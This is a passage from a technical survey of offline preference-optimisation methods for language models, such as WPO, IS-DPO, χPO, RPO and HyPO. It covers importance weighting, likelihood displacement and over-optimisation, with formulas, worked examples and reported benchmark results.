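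WPO omits the denominator, so it needs only the policy's own probabilities. This also makes it easier to use with public datasets, which often combine responses from several models. A developer may be unable to compute the probabilities that those models gave to their responses.

### Length normalisation

Raw response probabilities are far too small and too uneven to use as weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace them with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

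$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Consider two 200-token responses whose mean log probabilities per token differ by 0.2. The policy writes the likelier one $e^{40}$ times as often, a factor of about $2\times10^{17}$, but its normalised weight is only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times as large.

This solves the variance problem. If one pair in 10,000 had a raw weight $e^{40}$ times that of every other pair, the effective sample size would be 1. With a factor of 1.22, it would be almost 10,000.

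However, the normalised weights no longer weight pairs by how often the policy would produce them, so the weighted loss does not estimate the on-policy loss. They also ignore length, so a 10-token response and a 1,000-token response with the same mean log probability per token get the same weight, although the policy produces the short one far more often. A high effective sample size does not show that the weights are right, since plain DPO weights every pair equally and so has the highest possible effective sample size.

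Other methods flatten their weights in similar ways. *EPIC* (2026) describes GSPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole response. For a 200-token response, this is the same as raising the whole response's ratio to the power 0.005. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights to retrain the reward model. In their language-model experiments, they raise these weights to the power 0.001, which turns a factor of $e^{40}$ into 1.04.

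### Aligning the weights across prompts

A response can have a low probability either because the policy would not generate it or because the prompt allows many good answers and the policy spreads its probability over all of them. WPO is meant to reduce the weight only in the first case. Zhou and colleagues found that the normalised weights varied widely even among responses the policy had generated.

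They correct for this at each token. Greedy alignment divides the token's probability by that of the most likely token in the same position. Sampled alignment, their default, divides it by the probability that a randomly sampled token would have on average:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the policy is choosing among three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The denominator is 0.38, so the three tokens contribute factors of 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. In another position, the policy may spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens. Each has a probability of only 0.01, but the denominator is also 0.01, so the factor is 1. Responses from the policy itself then get weights close to 1 whether or not the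 prompt is open-ended.

### Results with only the stored pairs

Zhou and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-base with 7 billion parameters and Llama-3-Instruct with 8 billion on UltraFeedback's 63,000 pairs. The responses in those pairs came from other models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The table gives the trained models' length-controlled win rates, in percent, against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The DPO results and the main WPO results are averages over five runs.

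| Training | Mistral-base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO without alignment | 22.0 | not reported |
| WPO with greedy alignment | 23.0 | not reported |
| WPO with sampled alignment | 24.4 | 33.8 |

WPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on Mistral-base and 5.6 on Llama-3-Instruct. On Mistral-base, length-normalised weights alone added 1.4 points, and sampled alignment added another 2.4. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for DPO and 1.4 for WPO, so the contribution of each step is uncertain.

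On MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions, DPO and WPO had nearly identical average scores. But when GPT-4 compared their answers directly, WPO had a win rate of 60.1% on Mistral-base and 58.1% on Llama-3-Instruct, counting ties as half a win.

Reweighting also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate with other losses, from 25.0% to 29.4% for IPO, from 21.5% to 21.9% for SimPO, and from 14.9% to 21.1% for KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Zhou and colleagues used published checkpoints for the unweighted SimPO and KTO models instead of training their own, so other differences in training may explain some of those two gains. Unweighted IPO also scored slightly higher than WPO's weighted DPO, so choosing a different loss mattered about as much as reweighting on this measure.

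WPO was also more stable than DPO over five passes through the data. DPO's performance fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's held steady, and DPO's best result was lower than WPO's.

The improvement did not extend to every skill. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-Instruct scored 75.8% before preference training, 74.7% with DPO and 72.0% with WPO. Its average over six general benchmarks rose from 68.4% to 71.6% with DPO, but only to 70.2% with WPO.

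### How much of the same-data gap does WPO close?

The UltraFeedback results show that WPO improves on DPO, but they do not include on-policy training from the same preference data. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments do. They sampled pairs of responses from each fine-tuned starting model and labelled them with a large reward model. They trained the DPO and WPO policies directly on these pairs. For the on-policy runs, they trained a smaller reward model on the same pairs and used it to score the policy's new responses. The table shows each policy's win rate (%) against the dataset's reference responses, as judged by the large reward model.

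| Task and model | DPO | WPO | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 |

WPO improved on DPO in only three of the six settings in Ackermann and colleagues' figures, although they write that it did so consistently. In the three settings where on-policy training beat DPO, WPO closed about 17% of the gap for summaries with Pythia 1B, about 23% for summaries with Qwen, and none of it for chat with Pythia 1B. Only the first of these results averages several runs, so the percentages are rough.

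WPO may have had less to correct here than on UltraFeedback, because the stored responses came from the starting model. WPO also leaves out the denominator of the importance weight, which is the probability of each response under the model that generated it. That omission matters more in this setup because the developer knows those probabilities.

### The rejected response matters more

Zhou and colleagues also tested weighting each pair by only one of its two responses. Using only the rejected response's weight, $w(x,y_l)$, generally did about as well as full WPO. Using only the chosen response's weight, $w(x,y_w)$, always did worse than full WPO, and in most settings worse than unweighted DPO.

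A plausible reason is that the two responses have different roles in training. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response, which corrects a mistake if the policy often generates such responses but changes little in what users see if it almost never does. The chosen response can be useful even when the policy would rarely generate it, because it is better than the policy's usual answers. Weighting pairs by the chosen response's probability emphasises those whose better answer the policy is already likely to generate.

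This suggests that a developer with a fixed dataset should pay most attention to whether the rejected responses resemble the policy's own mistakes. The finding comes from one team and two models, and some settings included new data.

### WPO's hybrid results

WPO's best-known result, a win rate of 76.7% on AlpacaEval 2, came from training on newly sampled responses, not a fixed dataset. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues sampled five responses from Gemma-2-9b-it, added one from GPT-4-turbo, and used the reward model ArmoRM to select the best and worst. They call this mix of responses from the policy and another model the hybrid setting.

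In the hybrid runs with Mistral-base and Llama-3-Instruct, GPT-4-turbo wrote one of the six responses to each prompt and judged all six, so these runs included new labels. WPO reached 42.0% on Mistral-base and 45.8% on Llama-3-Instruct, while DPO reached 37.9% and 44.2% on the same data.

Replacing the original dataset with the hybrid one raised DPO's win rate by 17.3 points on Mistral-base and 16.0 on Llama-3-Instruct, about three to five times the gain from reweighting the original pairs with WPO. Part of the increase may come from learning to write like GPT-4-turbo, which was also the baseline on AlpacaEval 2.

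Zhou and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that WPO "does not fully bridge the performance gap between off-policy and on-policy RL".

### IS-DAAs: ratio weights with a cap

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* restores the denominator. Its method, IS-DAAs, multiplies the loss on each pair by the importance weight $\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$, capped at a maximum value. The method works with several losses, and its DPO version is called IS-DPO.

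The aim is to repair DPO's regularisation. Let $\rho_\theta = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the two log ratios. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately a constant, plus a term that rewards a larger $\rho_\theta$, plus a term proportional to $\rho_\theta^2$ that restrains it. If the responses come from the current policy, the squared term acts as a KL penalty, because

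$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w,y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\rho_\theta^2\Big] = C\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

for some constant $C$. With stored responses, this equality fails as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. The uncapped importance weights restore it, provided that the reference model wrote the data and can produce every response that the policy can.

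In a small simulation with four possible responses, the gradient of the unweighted squared term matched that of the KL penalty less and less as $\beta$ became small and the policy moved far from the reference model. The cosine similarity between them could even become negative. With importance weights, the two gradients stayed closely aligned.

In language-model training, the cap limits the variance but biases the estimate. In the example with A, B and C, a cap of 2 would reduce the weight of the pair B and C from 2.5 to 2, and its share of the weighted data from 48% to 43%. The bias always affects the pairs the policy has come to favour most, which on-policy training would use most often.

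At the other extreme, a developer can set every weight to 1, as plain DPO does. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses that choice for reinforcement learning. Setting every weight to 1 removes the variance caused by large weights but introduces a bias, which is zero when the policy matches the source of the data and grows as the two diverge.

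### What IS-DPO achieved

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and the summarisation dataset, with a separately trained reward model for both the labels and the final scores. With weak regularisation ($\beta = 0.01$), most of the other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off over two full passes and had the highest average win rate at every regularisation strength.

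The best run capped the logarithm of each pair's weight at 1. If the logarithm is natural, no pair could count more than about 2.7 times as much as at the start of training. Its summaries won about 92% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen summaries.

The gains were smaller on other datasets. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO won 6.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, DPO won 5.8%, and χPO, another offline method, won 6.9%. UltraFeedback's responses came from many models, so the reference model's probability is not the correct denominator for the importance weights there.

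These experiments mainly show that IS-DPO prevents over-optimisation. None of them included an on-policy run, so they do not measure how much of the on-policy advantage IS-DPO recovers.

The average importance ratio fell during training, which helps explain this result. The pair from the earlier DPO example, whose log ratios had dropped to −1 and −6, has an importance weight of $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009, so IS-DPO has almost stopped learning from it. Plain DPO would keep training on it at nearly the original rate. As more pairs lose weight, the updates shrink and training slows on its own.

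IS-DPO has no new responses to learn from, so it can only stop when the policy moves away from the old ones. This early stopping is useful, but an on-policy learner would instead generate new responses and continue to learn from them.

### Recent work on the same variance problem

Reinforcement learning for language models faces similar variance when it reuses responses from a slightly older policy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes selective importance sampling, which decides whether each token needs a correction. Let $w_t$ be the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for the token at position $t$, and let $M_t$ be the largest ratio for any token at that position. With probability $w_t/M_t$, the method accepts the token and sets its weight to 1. Otherwise, the token keeps the weight $w_t$.

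Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new policy gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and the acceptance probabilities are 53%, 67% and 100%. The accepted tokens alone follow the new policy exactly, but training also uses the rejected tokens, which introduces bias. The method always accepts the third token and gives it a weight of 1, so this token counts 20% of the time, as under the old policy, instead of 30%. This method also reduces variance but adds some bias.

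Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks from adding the method to three existing algorithms. Those algorithms regularly generate new responses and receive rewards for them, so the results do not show that the method would work on a fixed preference dataset.

### What no weight can supply

Better weights might reduce the variance or the bias, but they only change how much each stored response counts. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that WPO keeps DPO's objective, which depends only on the margin between the two responses. Training can therefore still make both responses less likely, and the weights do not control which other responses gain the lost probability.

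The formula for importance weighting can obscure this limit. It requires only that the reference model could have written every response the policy might write, which is always true of a language model because it gives every response some positive probability. But a dataset contains only the responses the model actually wrote. In the example with $y_3$, 37% of the possible datasets do not contain this response, so its weighted count in them is zero, even if the best policy would give it 60% of the time. In the other datasets, each occurrence has a weight of 60, which makes the estimate correct on average across all possible datasets. That average does not help a developer whose dataset lacks $y_3$, because there is no stored copy of the response to reweight.

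## Can regularisation keep offline training within what the data support?

Regularisation is meant to control which responses gain probability when the stored ones lose it, which reweighting cannot do. It adds a penalty or changes the loss to keep the policy from drifting towards responses for which the data provide little evidence. DPO should already have this protection, because its loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

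### Why DPO's own penalty is not enough

DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the stored responses, and raising $\beta$ does not change this. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that $\beta$ scales the gradient from each pair but cannot change its direction.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* how little the loss constrains the policy. Each preference pair fixes at most one number, the difference between the two responses' log ratios. A dataset of 100,000 pairs therefore fixes at most 100,000 differences, but a single prompt has far more possible responses than that. Any change to the policy that preserves those differences leaves the loss unchanged. Song and colleagues' three-response counterexample is a small case of this.

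Rafailov and colleagues also tested this on a toy task, in which a small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on one sequence of actions, then trained it to prefer that sequence to one other. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss reaches zero once the gap between the two responses is large enough. With all three, both training sequences became less likely, and sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

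### When the chosen response loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They found both kinds in a very simple setting. Each prompt gave a model a statement and asked for a one-token answer on whether it agreed. Each run trained the model with DPO on one prompt and one preference pair. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

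| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

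The catastrophic cases are those in which the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. To see why, recall that a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden representation $h$ with a vector $W_z$ that belongs to the token $z$. Training on one pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The score of every other token then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

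If the two vectors are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for No, (−2, 1) for Never and (1, 1) for Yes, so that the first number measures agreement. Subtracting the vector for Never from the vector for No gives (1, 0). Moving $h$ one unit in that direction lowers the score of No by 1 and the score of Never by 2, and raises the score of Yes by 1.

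| Token | Before training | After one unit | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 90% | 70% | 25% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Yes | 5% | 29% | 75% |

The DPO loss falls throughout, because No becomes ever more likely relative to Never. Meanwhile the model changes its answer to Yes.

For longer responses, the hidden representations matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations over the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score,

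$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

and predict that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset, with no samples or new labels. They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained it. A simpler measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

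The effect can undo safety training. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from an already fairly safe model, had a judge model mark refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

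Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Similarly, Xu and colleagues made DPO much safer on SafeRLHF by removing pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe, but this also made it less helpful. Razin and colleagues trained only for refusal, so their experiment does not show how filtering affects helpfulness.

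Chosen responses can lose probability harmlessly when a model extrapolates correctly to better ones. Rafailov and colleagues give another harmless reason, which applies when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so that these look like samples from it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

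The right side is zero at the start and negative for any other policy, so the chosen responses must, on average, lose probability if the policy changes at all. In their experiments, win rates rose as this probability fell, and dropped only after it had fallen far enough.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgements. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can be wrong outside the training data in the same way.

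Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak regularisation, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

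The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and got worse almost immediately. IPO held up better than the other two, and its largest model showed little or no decline. A formula first fitted to RLHF also described the win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks when $\log d = a/b - 1$.

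A developer who cannot get new judgements has no easy way to find this peak. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. They did not choose a stopping point, and finding one from their curves requires GPT-4 to judge new responses, which means collecting new labels. A remedy that works over a wide range of settings is therefore more useful to this developer than one with a slightly higher peak win rate.

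### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy rewards the policy for keeping the chosen responses likely. Liu and colleagues call their version Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). With the chosen responses as the text to imitate, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the new term. DPO-Positive, proposed earlier in 2024 by Pal and colleagues, also regularises DPO towards the chosen responses.

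In the earlier DPO example, one policy gave the chosen and rejected responses log probabilities of −38 and −41, the other gave them −41 and −44, and both had a DPO loss of 0.474. With $\eta = 0.01$, the total losses are 0.854 and 0.884, so the loss now favours the first policy, which kept the chosen response more likely.

Liu and colleagues derive this loss from a form of pessimism. They look for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, which scores the policy as low as possible while still fitting the recorded preferences reasonably well. Under regularity conditions, this game reduces to DPO plus an imitation term. They prove that the resulting policy's shortfall against any policy the data cover well shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs.

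In their experiments, RPO did better than DPO with two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models, both on prompts like those in training and on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a likelihood term also prevented the collapse but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

For text, the term directly constrains very little of the model's probability. Even a good 200-token response has a tiny probability, so the term can keep all the stored responses likely while accounting for almost none of the total. The rest can still shift to any other responses, and the term influences where it goes only through generalisation, when imitating the chosen response also makes similar responses more likely.

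### Pessimism over several reward models

A fixed dataset usually fits many reward models about equally well. They tend to agree on responses like those in the data and may disagree elsewhere. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, propose training for the worst case over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models. In outline, the aim is

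$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with every reward measured from the same baseline. Suppose three reward models give a familiar response scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one −3, 2 and 4. Both average 1.0, but the worst scores are 0.9 and −3, so a pessimistic policy prefers the familiar response. This protects only against errors on which the models disagree. If all three learned from the same data that longer answers are better, the worst case contains that mistake too.

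Fisch and colleagues show that a developer can pursue this aim without solving the inner problem at every step. The loss that trains a policy to reproduce a reward model's scores needs only one extra term, a forward KL penalty, which is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ from the reference model to the policy. They also add this penalty directly to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

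The plausible reward models are then all implicit rewards whose DPO loss is close to the minimum. They include moderate rewards even when the data look unanimous, because raising the gap between two responses' implicit rewards from 5 to infinity lowers the loss on that pair only from 0.0067 to zero. A small tolerance is therefore enough to include the smaller gap.

Apart from a constant, the forward KL penalty is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference model's responses. It is therefore a likelihood term like the one in RPO, except that it trains the model to imitate the reference model's responses. The two methods have different justifications, but their losses are nearly the same and have the same weakness.

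Suppose the reference model gives some response once in 100 million attempts, while a policy gives it half the time and halves the probability of every other response. The table compares three measures of how far this policy has moved from the reference model.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)]$ | 0.69 |
| KL divergence in the RLHF objective | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ | 8.5 |
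| Average probability ratio | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ | 25 million |

When the usual responses become half as likely, forward KL measures that drop, but it barely depends on whether the lost probability went to one bizarre response or to many reasonable ones.

### The chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, χPO, on the last measure in the table. This measure, $\mathcal{C}^\pi$, equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model.

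The reason for using it is a short calculation. Suppose a learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference model's responses. If $\Delta$ is the error on one response, the average error on the policy's responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]} = \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}$$

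by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ limits how much the error can grow when the policy leaves the data, and penalising it is a form of pessimism.

Huang and colleagues put this penalty into the RLHF objective alongside the usual KL divergence and repeat the derivation of DPO. They keep the KL divergence because the chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the derivation breaks down. The logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then becomes

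$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big) - \beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\right]\right)\right]$$

where clip keeps the difference within twice the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$.

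For small ratios, $\log z$ dominates, and the method behaves like DPO. For large ratios, $z$ dominates, so a modest increase in probability gives a large implicit reward. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, one response keeps its original probability, and the data imply that another response's reward is higher by 1. DPO has to make the better response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely, whereas χPO makes it only about 8.8 times more likely, since $8.8 + \log 8.8 \approx 11$ and $\phi(1) = 1$. In general, the best policy under KL regularisation can raise a probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, while under the mixed penalty the limit is about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$.

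The main theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. For a suitable $\beta$, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward without any penalty, $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the developer could train, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The data need to cover only $\pi^*$, whereas for DPO's guarantee they must cover every policy. In the earlier example with $y_3$, where the best policy gave a response 60% of the time and the reference model gave it 1% of the time, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ is about 36, so the same guarantee requires about 36 times as many pairs as for a policy identical to the reference model.

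The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the developer could train the best regularised policy. Choosing the ideal $\beta$ also requires knowing $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$. If this value is unknown, the bound grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ itself instead of its square root. With rewards between 0 and 5, the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ alone is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be informative for any dataset of realistic size.

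The bound on implicit rewards must also hold for responses outside the dataset. This assumption is important because the χPO loss, like DPO's, depends only on the stored pairs. In the three-response counterexample, the loss would not penalise the probability that shifts to the third response. Huang and colleagues note that a developer could in theory discard every policy that breaks the bound, but in practice they rely on the clipping, which acts on the stored pairs.

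### What caution saves and what it costs

Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses, two of them rare. With 100 pairs, there is about a 13% chance that the dataset contains neither rare response. Two reward functions then fit the data equally well, but they differ in which rare response is good. The table shows what happens with $\beta = 0.1$ if the learner picks the wrong function.

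| Response | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare and best | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | below 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The reference model has an average true reward of 0.26. DPO lowers this to 0.20, while χPO raises it to 0.47, close to the 0.5 that always giving the decent response would yield. DPO also makes both common responses less likely, a case of likelihood displacement that harms the policy.

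If the learner picks the right reward function, the order reverses, and DPO reaches 0.80 while χPO stays at about 0.50. If it is equally likely to pick either one, the two methods do about equally well on average. Pessimism helps on average only when the learned reward usually overestimates the quality of unfamiliar responses. That is plausible for language, where most word sequences that a model rarely produces are poor answers.

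A likelihood term, which rewards imitating the common responses, does not help here because both candidate policies give those responses exactly the same probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with such a term fails on this kind of example. The earlier guarantees, including the one by Liu and colleagues, avoid this failure by assuming convexity, which roughly means that averaging two available policies or reward models gives another available one. Language models with a fixed architecture don't have this property.

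The 2025 version of the χPO paper includes a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives the win rates in percent.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
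| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's usual setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO tolerates bad settings better, which is useful to a developer who cannot test many of them, but it still lost more than 8 points after four passes with $\beta = 0.05$. The 2025 paper that introduced IS-DAAs also found χPO only slightly ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Neither test included an on-policy run.

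### HyPO: measuring the drift with unlabelled samples

The methods so far infer from stored text what the policy might be doing elsewhere. A developer with computing power to spare can sample from the policy and look. HyPO, the method by Song and colleagues, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

To estimate the penalty, the method generates responses from the current policy at each step and computes $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each. It then lowers each response's probability in proportion to its log ratio. In the table of three measures, the bizarre response would make up half the samples and have a log ratio of 17.7, so the penalty would immediately start lowering its probability.

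Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per setting.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had higher win rates and stayed closer to the reference model at both model sizes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that its win rates are still below those published for PPO in a similar setup. However, HyPO does not need a reward model or the value network that PPO trains alongside the policy.

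The general chat experiment compared DPO and HyPO by training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% before training to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

That pattern fits the information available from the samples. They can be used to measure whether a response has become more likely, but they don't include any measure of its quality. The penalty therefore discourages an excellent new answer as strongly as a bizarre one with the same log ratio. PPO also scores each sample with a reward model, and a high score can outweigh the penalty.

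### Is the best covered policy good enough?

Regularisation can keep a policy from getting worse where the data provide no information. At best, it brings the policy close to the best one that the data cover. In theory, this is all a developer needs if coverage is good. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for plain DPO under global coverage, and χPO approaches any policy whose $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is small, given enough pairs.

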